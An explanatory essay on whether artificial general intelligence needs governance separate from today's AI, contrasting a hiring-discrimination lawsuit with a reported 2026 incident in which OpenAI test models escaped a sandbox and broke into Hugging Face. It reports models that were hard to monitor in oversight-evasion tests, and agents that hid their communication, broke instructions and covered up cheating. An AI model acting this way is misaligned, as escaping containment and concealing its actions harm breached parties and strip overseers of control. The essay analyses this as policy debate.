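# Artificial General Intelligence as a Separate Governance Problem from Near-Term AI

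## What does it mean to treat AGI as a separate governance problem?

AI governance covers the laws, standards, public bodies and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some writers and officials hold that AGI poses a different problem from today's AI products and needs its own governance tools. Others hold that a society that governs today's AI democratically is already building the institutions AGI will need. A lawsuit over a hiring tool and a security breach at an AI laboratory illustrate the two positions.

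Employers use software from Workday, a human-resources company, to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023. He said that its system had rejected him between 80 and 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the applicants argue disparate impact. Under that theory, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they don't have to prove intent but try to show that the tools produce statistically worse outcomes for protected groups. They rely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Americans with Disabilities Act and a California employment statute, so most of the law involved is older than the technology. Workday says that its tools make no hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications. In November 2026 the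 company asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. By then more than 15,000 people had joined the age-discrimination part of the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety tests because it had determined that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been harder to monitor than it wanted during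 tests of whether Astra could evade oversight. The company later abandoned the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

A court can compensate rejected applicants years later. In the OpenAI case, people worry mostly about what a more capable model might do before anyone could go to court.

### The terms

Near-term AI means AI systems that are in use or soon will be, together with the harms they cause in settings such as hiring, policing or medicine. Workday's hiring software is an example.

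AGI is harder to define. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, use the term for systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They concede that this is vague and that no definition is generally accepted. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine reasoning, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed a vast amount of training to learn each new job might meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

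Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive fields. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. Musser points out that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The distinction matters for governance because some dangers require a high level of ability but not breadth. A model that outclassed every human hacker would be a serious problem even if it were bad at everything else.

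### Four claims that people run together

When someone says that AGI is a separate governance problem, they may be asserting any of the following:

- AGI is a different problem from near-term AI.
- AGI needs different governance tools.
- AGI needs different institutions.
- Governments should deal with near-term AI first.

To treat AGI as a separate governance problem is to claim that it differs from near-term AI in ways that call for different tools. The usual argument for putting near-term AI first, called the sequencing argument, is that governing near-term AI builds institutions that can later govern AGI.

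A different problem does not always need a different policy tool. Governments license both pharmacists and pilots, whose mistakes have little in common. Nor does a new tool always need a new body. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that such companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities before release and let third parties audit them. The sample leaned towards people already working on AGI safety, so the figure is weak evidence of wider opinion. Schuett and colleagues also sketch how these practices could become rules. Companies try them out, the good ones spread, standards bodies write them down and legislators put them into law. The paper names existing bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization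 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and suggests the EU's AI Act as a possible legal home. Although testing for dangerous capabilities would make little sense for software that sorts résumés, nothing in the scheme requires a new agency.

The claim about order differs more from the others because it concerns time and priority. Someone who accepts everything else on the list and wants a new international body to inspect the training of the most capable models has a good reason to start today, alongside the work on hiring tools or even ahead of it, because treaties take years. Someone else might agree that AGI will need such a body but think there is enough time to wait, and that officials will design it better after ten years of practice on simpler systems.

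Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) write in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that there is time to solve today's problems before anything more advanced arrives if progress will be slow and gradual, but that preparation becomes much more urgent if it will be fast or sudden. The case for dealing with near-term AI first therefore depends on a forecast, and forecasts have changed. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By the autumn of 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His dates deserve somewhat less weight because he runs a company that is trying to build AGI and has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments take notice. But a legislature that scheduled its work around the older estimate would now have to ask whether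 that schedule still makes sense.

Someone can also favour starting with near-term AI while caring little whether AGI is a separate problem. One of the earliest writers to describe the dispute came close to this position.

### How the division arose

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls people "futurists" if they say attention should go to radically transformative AI that may come later, and "presentists" if they say it should go to AI that exists or is about to. Baum traces the futurists to the field's first decades, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When the field's early hopes failed, funding and confidence shrank, and most researchers turned to narrow systems with a practical use. Many of them came to see talk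 of human-level machines as a threat to the field's respectability.

Two things then revived the quarrel. Deep learning, a method of training large neural networks, began to work well enough for real products, which gave the presentists more to worry about and made the futurists' predictions look less far-fetched. And in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which led many people to take the futurist view seriously. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, replied in the *New York Times* in 2016 that fear of superhuman machines was a distraction from discrimination by existing ones, an early statement of what is now called the distraction argument. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

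Baum thought the divide between presentists and futurists mattered less than whether people wanted to build AI for the good of society or for its intellectual interest, a question on which many in both groups agreed. He proposed work that would serve both groups, such as changing the norms of AI researchers and writing policy that improves the effects of all AI. He added that in practice it would often help to emphasize near-term AI, because more researchers and policymakers were interested in it. Baum only partly anticipated the sequencing argument, since interest in near-term AI such as hiring tools is no evidence that the institutions built to police it could handle AGI.

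A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made a more substantive case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, calling the perceived gap between the two research communities a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about current policy because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could shape what happens later. People worried about the present could use the other community's forecasting. This argument supports connecting the two communities but doesn't settle which work should come first. If choices made now shape later outcomes, that is equally a reason to govern near-term AI well and to bring AGI into the discussion before those choices become hard to change.

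### What "near" and "long" leave out

Both of these attempts at peace kept the vocabulary of time. Prunkl and Whittlestone questioned the vocabulary. Writers who say "near-term" and "long-term", they found, mix up several things, sometimes within a single definition. They separated out four dimensions, each of which runs along a spectrum:

- capabilities: whether the AI in question exists now or is much more advanced;
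- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further ahead;
- certainty: whether people understand the issue well or have to speculate;
- extremity: whether the concern covers effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

The two opening cases show that whether a system exists today does little to determine its place on these scales. The Workday tools are at the near end of the capabilities scale. One of them compares a résumé with a job posting, and another finds past applicants for recruiters. The OpenAI models would have been far along the scale when Prunkl and Whittlestone published in 2020, yet in 2026 they were running on a company's computers. They remain more advanced than the Workday tools, but they are current AI systems by any reading of the phrase.

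Both cases combine immediate impacts with possible long-term ones. A rejected applicant loses a job now. But Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, and a screening system that kept the same groups out of work year after year could plausibly have them. The breach of Hugging Face was also immediate. The lasting effect people fear, a developer's permanent loss of control over a model, has not happened.

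The OpenAI breach is better documented than the alleged bias in Workday's hiring software, even though bias in hiring software is the standard example of a well-understood problem and escape from human control is the standard example of a speculative one. OpenAI itself disclosed the breach, while Workday disputes the basic facts of its case and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the applicants in the age group at all, as Bot Mutiny reports. It is still uncertain whether a stronger model would cause a disaster by escaping in a way that people could not reverse.

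The hiring case is large if extremity is measured, as it ordinarily is, by the number of people reached. Workday says in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* that it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024. Its lawyers say that the proposed classes would include millions of people, though they have no reason to understate the number because they are arguing that the classes are too big. The July breach reached far fewer people, and it counts as extreme only because of what a similar failure in a more powerful system could do. Someone who ranks problems by the harm already done and someone who ranks them by the worst plausible harm will therefore put these two cases in opposite orders, even if neither is mistaken about dates.

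### Why the time labels have weakened

For most of this history, both sides at least agreed that AGI lay in the future. That agreement ended in 2026.

On 3 September, at the briefing for Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival, and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not make this a formal claim in its launch materials. Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

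ARC Prize had tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions and that people can always solve. The model scored 62.7% under the conditions ARC Prize uses to compare all companies' models, and 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its internal reasoning between requests. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress but did not claim Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world does not. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, doubted that Astra was AGI for different reasons. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas had argued in 2023 that the language models of that time already amounted to AGI.

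More testing may not settle this, because the parties apply different standards and some have stated none. Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and neither did Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when he declared that AGI had arrived. By November Elon Musk was saying that superintelligence had arrived, without identifying the model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

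This matters for anyone who wants to write a rule that takes effect when AGI arrives. OpenAI and Microsoft once made AGI a trigger in a contract between them. Brockman told reporters at the September briefing that the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). If two companies with good lawyers and a shared commercial interest gave up on using the word as a trigger, a legislature should expect trouble with it too.

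The dispute also affects the case for governing near-term AI first. If Brockman is right, AGI is already a product in use, and the two problems exist at once. Even if he is wrong, a model escaped its developer's test environment in the same year that thousands of job applicants were pressing their case against Workday. The control problem that writers associate with AGI has begun to appear in systems that many experts refuse to call AGI, and some critics take this as a sign that there was never a boundary between AGI and near-term AI. A government can still start with hiring tools, but it can no longer justify that choice simply by saying that the control problem belongs to the future. It would have to show that what it builds to govern hiring tools will also help with the control problem, and will do so in time.

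## Why might AGI need different tools from the AI already in use?

People who doubt that rules for hiring software would help anyone control a more capable model usually rely on some or all of five premises:

1. Some of the harm AGI could do is permanent, so regulators cannot learn from the first failure.
2. A model can do harm in training or internal testing, before any product exists.
3. A general system has no fixed use for a law to regulate.
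4. Only a few developers can build such a system, so governments can concentrate on them and on the chips they need.
5. One country's failure could harm all the others, so national law is not enough.

Each premise supports a different tool, and someone can accept one premise without accepting the others. For example, a government that worried only about AGI's lack of a fixed use might rewrite its domestic law and see no need for a treaty.

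### Permanent harm and advance approval

Most regulation improves through failure. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. Discrimination verdicts also compensate rejected job applicants and warn other employers. But this works only if people can still correct the mistake afterwards. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures think tank, warns that with AGI they might not be able to. He worries that companies will connect deceptive, self-improving systems to infrastructure and permanently lose control of them.

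Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain kind of harm has a 20% chance of happening each year until regulators write a rule against it, and that they write the rule only after the first case. If society can recover from that case, the rule prevents any more, but if it can't, the rule comes too late. The chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of disaster over the decade is about 89%. A rule made beforehand that halves the yearly chance lowers this to about 65%.

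That is still a terrible risk, so a government in this position would want a stricter rule, and it might need time to learn how to write one. The table compares some options, using figures that are all invented or calculated from invented ones. The weak rule cuts the yearly chance to 10% and the strict rule to 1%.

| Policy | Chance of disaster within ten years |
|---|---|
| No rule until the first case | 89% |
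| Weak rule from the start | 65% |
| No rule for three years, then the strict rule | 52% |
| Weak rule for three years, then the strict rule | 32% |
| Strict rule from the start | 10% |

Waiting three years to practise on simpler systems would be worthwhile if that were the only way to get the strict rule, but a government would do much better to adopt the weak rule while it practised. The example therefore supports learning from near-term AI, but not delaying rules for AGI.

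This premise leads to advance approval, under which a developer must convince a regulator that a system is safe before building or releasing it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants developers of the most dangerous systems to guarantee safety and controllability before development begins, with lighter supervision for weaker or more specialized systems. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

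It is hard to write a good rule against something that has never happened. Regulators may forbid the wrong thing and delay useful products. The result in the example also depends on the 20% figure. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the risk over ten years would be about 1%, and the weak rule would remove only half a percentage point of it. Nobody knows the true figure. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that a UN scientific brief of September 2026 warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that such warnings came from the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone.

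Supporters of advance approval can reply that even a small chance of a permanent loss may justify an expensive precaution, and that regulators can learn from less serious failures, such as a model that deceives its testers. But opponents can also cite these failures. If AI develops gradually enough to give plenty of warning, as writers who regard it as a normal technology expect, ordinary learning from accidents may be enough. Advance approval is most valuable if failures could go from minor to permanent with little in between. Permanent harm might also accumulate from many small failures of ordinary systems, in which case the risk of such harm would not distinguish AGI from them.

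### Harm before there is a product

A résumé-screening program cannot reject anyone until an employer uses it, so a law that applies when the program is sold or used comes early enough. A model that can act on a computer network may do damage during development. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. A rule that took effect only when a company released a model would not have applied.

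This premise supports oversight of training. Aguirre proposes that developers use a common standard to measure and report all the computation that goes into training and running their models, and that regulators have technical means of checking the reports. A regulator that knew about a large training run in advance could ask the developer what capabilities it expected the model to have, and could require tests before anyone connected the model to the internet. Governments already inspect laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, whether or not they sell anything.

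Critics can point out that existing law also applies before a developer releases a product. Many countries punish people who break into computers, and a victim can often sue a company whose carelessness caused the damage. Inspectors of training runs would also see trade secrets and spend much of their time on runs that turned out to be harmless. Liability leaves the developer, who knows the model best, to decide which precautions are worth taking.

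Aguirre also wants to strengthen liability. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, while those who built more limited systems could earn protection from such claims. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason for caution once the possible damage exceeds that amount. A lawsuit also cannot reverse a permanent loss of control. Liability might be most of what is needed for a breach that the victim can repair, but the case for supervising training depends heavily on the possibility of harm too large or too lasting for a court to put right.

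### Systems without a fixed use

A use-based rule applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as deciding whom to hire. Legislators can list the purposes that worry them because most products have only a few. They can't do this for a system that does tasks as different as drafting contracts and looking for software flaws. Glenn imagines an AGI that receives an objective, searches databases, telephones people and rewrites its own code to gain abilities it lacks. No list of uses would cover everything it might do to achieve that objective.

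The alternative is a model-based rule, which applies because of some property of the model or its developer, however people use the model. Legislators have to choose that property, and Aguirre proposes a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chatbot that waits for instructions at each step, for example, may be general and intelligent but has little autonomy. He thinks people can govern even very powerful tools of this kind by familiar means, and would keep the strictest rules for systems that score highly on all three.

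Similarly, participants in a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarized thought that definitions based on benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate large parts of research and development, work independently for long periods or affect military outcomes.

Generality alone is a weak reason to give up rules based on how AI is used. Electricity and computers also have many uses, and governments regulate many of those uses separately. The same model error matters more in a hospital than in a video game, but a rule based only on the model would treat the two alike.

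Autonomy is a better argument for different tools. Use-based rules assume that a person or company chooses what the system is for. If an autonomous system takes a harmful step that neither its developer nor its customer chose, it is much less clear what use a law should have prohibited. Glenn sees this as the main difference between AGI and earlier technologies, whose risks came mostly from human misuse. He thinks AGI needs rules for what it does on its own as well as rules for misuse. On this argument, model-based rules would supplement use-based ones, so an employer that used AGI to reject applicants would still have to obey discrimination law.

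### A few developers and their chips

The premise about developers and chips concerns whether governments can control AGI, unlike the other premises, which concern why they might need to. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make them. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers, according to UN India's *AI explained*. A regulator might be able to monitor a small number of factories and data centres, though it could never visit every firm that adapts a chatbot for recruitment.

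The mildest compute control is a threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer takes on extra duties. Aguirre goes further and asks for hard caps on the computation used to train a model, which would limit how capable it could become, and on the computation used to run it, which would limit how fast it could operate. He suggests that chips could enforce the caps with security features like those in modern phones.

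But the concentration may not last. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence becomes cheaper to build every year and that the number of groups trying to build it was growing rapidly. They gave this as a reason not to try to stop its development, which would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. The falling cost is also a problem for any fixed compute threshold. If, to take another invented figure, the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a developer could reach that ability with about 3% of the original amount, far below the threshold.

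Regulators could keep lowering the compute threshold, but they would then have more and more developers to watch. A more modest defence of compute controls is that the largest developers will probably reach new abilities first, so controlling them would give everyone else time to prepare, even if those abilities later became cheap. However, these controls work best while AGI is concentrated in a few companies or countries, and Glenn counts that concentration among AGI's main dangers.

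### Failures that cross borders

A biased hiring tool mainly harms people where employers use it, and local courts can deal with it. An AI agent with an internet connection can reach computers anywhere. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The incident shows how a developer in one country can cause trouble for a distant government, though nothing about it suggests a global catastrophe.

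In their *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) suggest a treaty to prevent any country from imposing unacceptable risks on the rest. A core group of countries would make a first agreement, which would eventually apply to every country. The paper also outlines a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint research laboratory and a way of settling disputes.

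A treaty needs the consent of the countries it is meant to restrain, and the United States, the most important of them, has refused. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 countries had called for mandatory safeguards on advanced AI shortly before, without the support of the United States or China. An agreement that excluded those two countries would leave out most of the computing power.

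Glenn replies that fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led the Cold War powers to negotiate, and that fear of an AGI race could do the same. But he also writes that the dangers of global warming have been known for decades and there is still no international system that can reverse it. So far the two leading AI powers have agreed only a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal is worth having, but telling a rival about an accident is a much smaller concession than letting its inspectors into a data centre.

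The concentration of computing power also makes a treaty less urgent. As long as most of that power is in the United States, American law alone could reach many of the developers able to build AGI. A treaty would become more necessary as that ability spread to other countries, and by then compute controls would be harder to apply.

### OpenAI's 2023 statement

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published their statement about superintelligence, rather than AGI, on 22 May 2023, when all three were leading OpenAI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They said superintelligence would need "special treatment and coordination", and that we could not wait to react because it might pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

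They made three proposals. First, the leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability grows each year. Second, an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, should supervise any project above a certain level of capability or resources such as compute. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deployed and secured their models. Third, researchers need to work out how to make superintelligence safe, which the three men called an open question.

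The authority could take shape gradually. Companies would first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into law. The authority would deal with existential risk and let national governments decide matters such as what an AI may say.

OpenAI proposed exempting models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences, audits and similar burdens. It thought the risks of 2023 systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely ways of handling them were appropriate. It said people must reduce those risks too, but argued that applying the same standards to much weaker technology would weaken the focus on superintelligence.

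The exemption followed logically from the claim that superintelligence is a separate problem. It was also convenient for OpenAI, whose products at the time would all have been exempt from the new authority. Quartz objected in a 2023 article that it was unclear which models would fall below the threshold, for which OpenAI gave no number or test. OpenAI's statement was more specific about what the authority should do than about when a developer would be subject to it. A company that expects to approach such a threshold has an obvious interest in where it is set.

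OpenAI also wanted strong public oversight and said that people around the world should democratically decide the limits for AI systems, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The plan therefore assumed a democratic capacity that nobody had built. Supporters of the sequencing argument hope to gain this capacity, among other things, from governing near-term AI.

### The Council of Presidents' expert panel

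The next statement came from people with no such products to sell, although several had long campaigned on the risks of AGI. At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, called for a panel of AGI experts. The council is a nonprofit, according to Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel*, and doesn't speak for the UN, despite headlines such as NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*. Glenn chaired the panel, whose nine members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. Their report appeared in May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

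The panel's central argument was that today's risks come mainly from people misusing AI, whereas AGI could make and carry out catastrophic plans by itself. It listed six things that might follow if governments did nothing:

- irreversible loss of human control;
- new weapons of mass destruction;
- attacks on critical infrastructure;
- concentration of power, with greater inequality and instability;
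- threats to humanity's existence;
- loss of the benefits that well-managed AGI could bring.

The argument about autonomy supports some of these fears better than others. The panel described terrorists and criminals using AGI to attack power grids, and companies using it to build monopolies. These would be familiar kinds of misuse with a stronger tool. Their scale might still justify new rules, but AGI's ability to act independently would not be the reason.

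The Spanish edition, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), includes the panel's terms of reference. The council asked the panel to concentrate on AGI that did not yet exist, leave aside narrower forms of AI, and stress the urgency of the matter. The panel's assignment therefore already treated AGI as a separate problem. The panel's report shows that respected experts could make a case for separate governance, but the council did not ask them to compare this with extending the rules for existing AI.

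The panel made five recommendations. It wanted the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI, where governments would consider the other four:

- a global observatory to track AGI research and give governments early warnings;
- an international system to identify good practice and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy;
- a UN framework convention with levels of risk, matching duties and "red lines" that developers must not cross;
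- a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, with the IAEA as one possible model.

Responses under the convention would depend on the level of risk, ranging from common standards and licences to joint international research facilities for the most dangerous work. The observatory would draw on the UN's new scientific panel on AI and on UNESCO's method for assessing countries' readiness for AI. So even these specialized proposals relied partly on institutions that cover AI in general.

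Certification would be the hardest part to put into practice. The panel wanted certifiers to verify that an AGI shared human values, stayed under control and did not deceive people. Yet *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) reproduces a passage in which the panel wrote that leading developers had no viable proposal for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. Until researchers know how to establish the required properties, an honest certifier might have to refuse every application, and the system would amount to a ban.

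The council formally sent the report to the president of the General Assembly. A year later, the special session was still only a proposal. In May 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026) listed a request from member states for the session among ideas for the council to discuss.

### Glenn's three kinds of AI

The panel's approach matched a division that Glenn had been using for years, including in a presentation to government foresight specialists at the OECD (Glenn, 2021, *Global Governance of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*). He separates artificial narrow intelligence, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence, and argues that each has very different effects and needs very different regulation.

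Glenn compares the AI already in use, AGI and superintelligence to children, teenagers and adults. Parents control a young child's clothes, food and bedtime, but they have only some influence over a teenager and no control over an adult, so they have to do their work before the child grows up. Glenn thinks people may never be able to control superintelligence directly, but they can still decide how developers create, license and use the AGI that might turn into it. He therefore wants national licensing systems for AGI as well as a UN agency. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he complained that neither the existing UN resolutions on AI nor the AI laws of the EU and China dealt with AGI.

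Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes a letter to the president of the General Assembly requesting a single UN convention, with one section of rules for narrow AI and another for AGI. The letter's supporters hoped this might lead to one agency for all AI.

A regulator would have more trouble with the categories. Glenn's narrow class is broad, ranging from software that diagnoses cancer to generative AI that answers questions, writes code and makes films. He puts AI agents and general-purpose AI in a grey area between narrow and general. In his 2026 review, he also divided AGI into three stages. Early AGI is AGI in the ordinary sense, and he noted that some people think it has already arrived. The middle stage, perhaps two to five years away, is AGI that can rewrite its own code and keep improving itself. In the last stage, AGI becomes superintelligence.

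A licensing law for all AGI might cover products that companies already sell. A law that applied only once a system began improving itself would leave those products under the ordinary rules, but regulators would need a way to detect the change before the developer lost control.

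## Is there a real boundary between the two problems?

A law that licensed AGI separately would need a boundary between AGI and other AI. Several writers doubt that such a boundary exists or matters much. Because their reasons differ, they recommend different policies.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made an influential case against the boundary in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They expect AI's capabilities to keep rising, but they deny that greater capability quickly becomes greater power over the world. They think people can stay in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

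Their argument depends on the steps between a laboratory's discovery and its effects. Someone has to turn the new method into a product. Other organizations then have to change how they work, learn which mistakes the product makes and satisfy regulators. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers spent more than two decades on self-driving cars because safety limited how fast the cars could learn on real roads.

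If this is right, there will be no moment when AGI arrives and everything changes. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, summarizes one as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Organizations also try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them from a shop, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

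Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they would rather strengthen spam filters, browsers and staff training than try to build a model that refuses to write such emails, since the model can't tell a fraudster from a marketer. They would regulate AI mostly through sector-specific rules. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, applies the same idea to the market power of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and recommends remedies that governments once used on railroads, such as a ban on discriminating between customers. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is not an argument against laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

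The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because people would still adopt them slowly. The two sides therefore disagree about both how fast AI will progress and whether a very capable system could do great harm without anyone adopting it.

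In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the balance between attack and defence to address misuse. They don't rely on slow adoption, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to change how it works. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and free access to them helped defenders, who know their own systems best. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the next stage will not be smooth, because schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

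Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can keep powerful AI scarce. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no such bottleneck for AI, and they estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. Supporters of compute controls would answer that advanced chips are, in a sense, a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure that won't keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long, though they accept that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

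The economic part of their view has held up better in 2026 than the security part. Their May essay quotes Derek Thompson, a journalist who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but agrees about jobs. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. These national figures show no sudden upheaval, though they can hide losses in particular groups. In August the two men published evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. That counts against a self-improvement loop being close, but two case studies are limited evidence.

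The breach of Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their view. Their 2025 essay located AI's risks mainly in deployment, but OpenAI was still testing the models that broke in. Hugging Face had not decided to trust the models with anything, so the slow process by which organizations try out a product gave no protection. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers claim no special expertise in AI, says the agents communicated secretly through message boards, violated their instructions and covered up their cheating. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and says new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. The article may be right about volition, but a regulator would want to prevent the break-in either way.

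Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that market forces would keep AI under control, because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be commercially viable. OpenAI's conduct only partly supports this. The company abandoned the rollout of GPT-6 Astra's successor, but it released Astra even though it had found the model harder to monitor than it wanted.

In 2026, Narayanan still said that AI's effects will take "decades, not months or years", although he called existential threats a valid thing to worry about (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*). Introducing an October interview with him in *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, Klein (2026) described his view that past revolutionary technologies offer a road map for AI.

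That road map may work well for some harms and badly for others. Mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to adopt AI, which gives governments time to respond, whereas a computer break-in requires only one capable model and a network connection. The boundary between harms that depend on wide adoption and harms that don't is real, but it doesn't separate AGI from near-term AI, because a narrow hacking system could also cause harm without being widely adopted.

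### Harms that add up

Narayanan and Kapoor think people exaggerate the danger of superintelligence, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that people underestimate where AI's ordinary harms could lead. Most writers have imagined a *decisive* existential catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She adds an *accumulative* type, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

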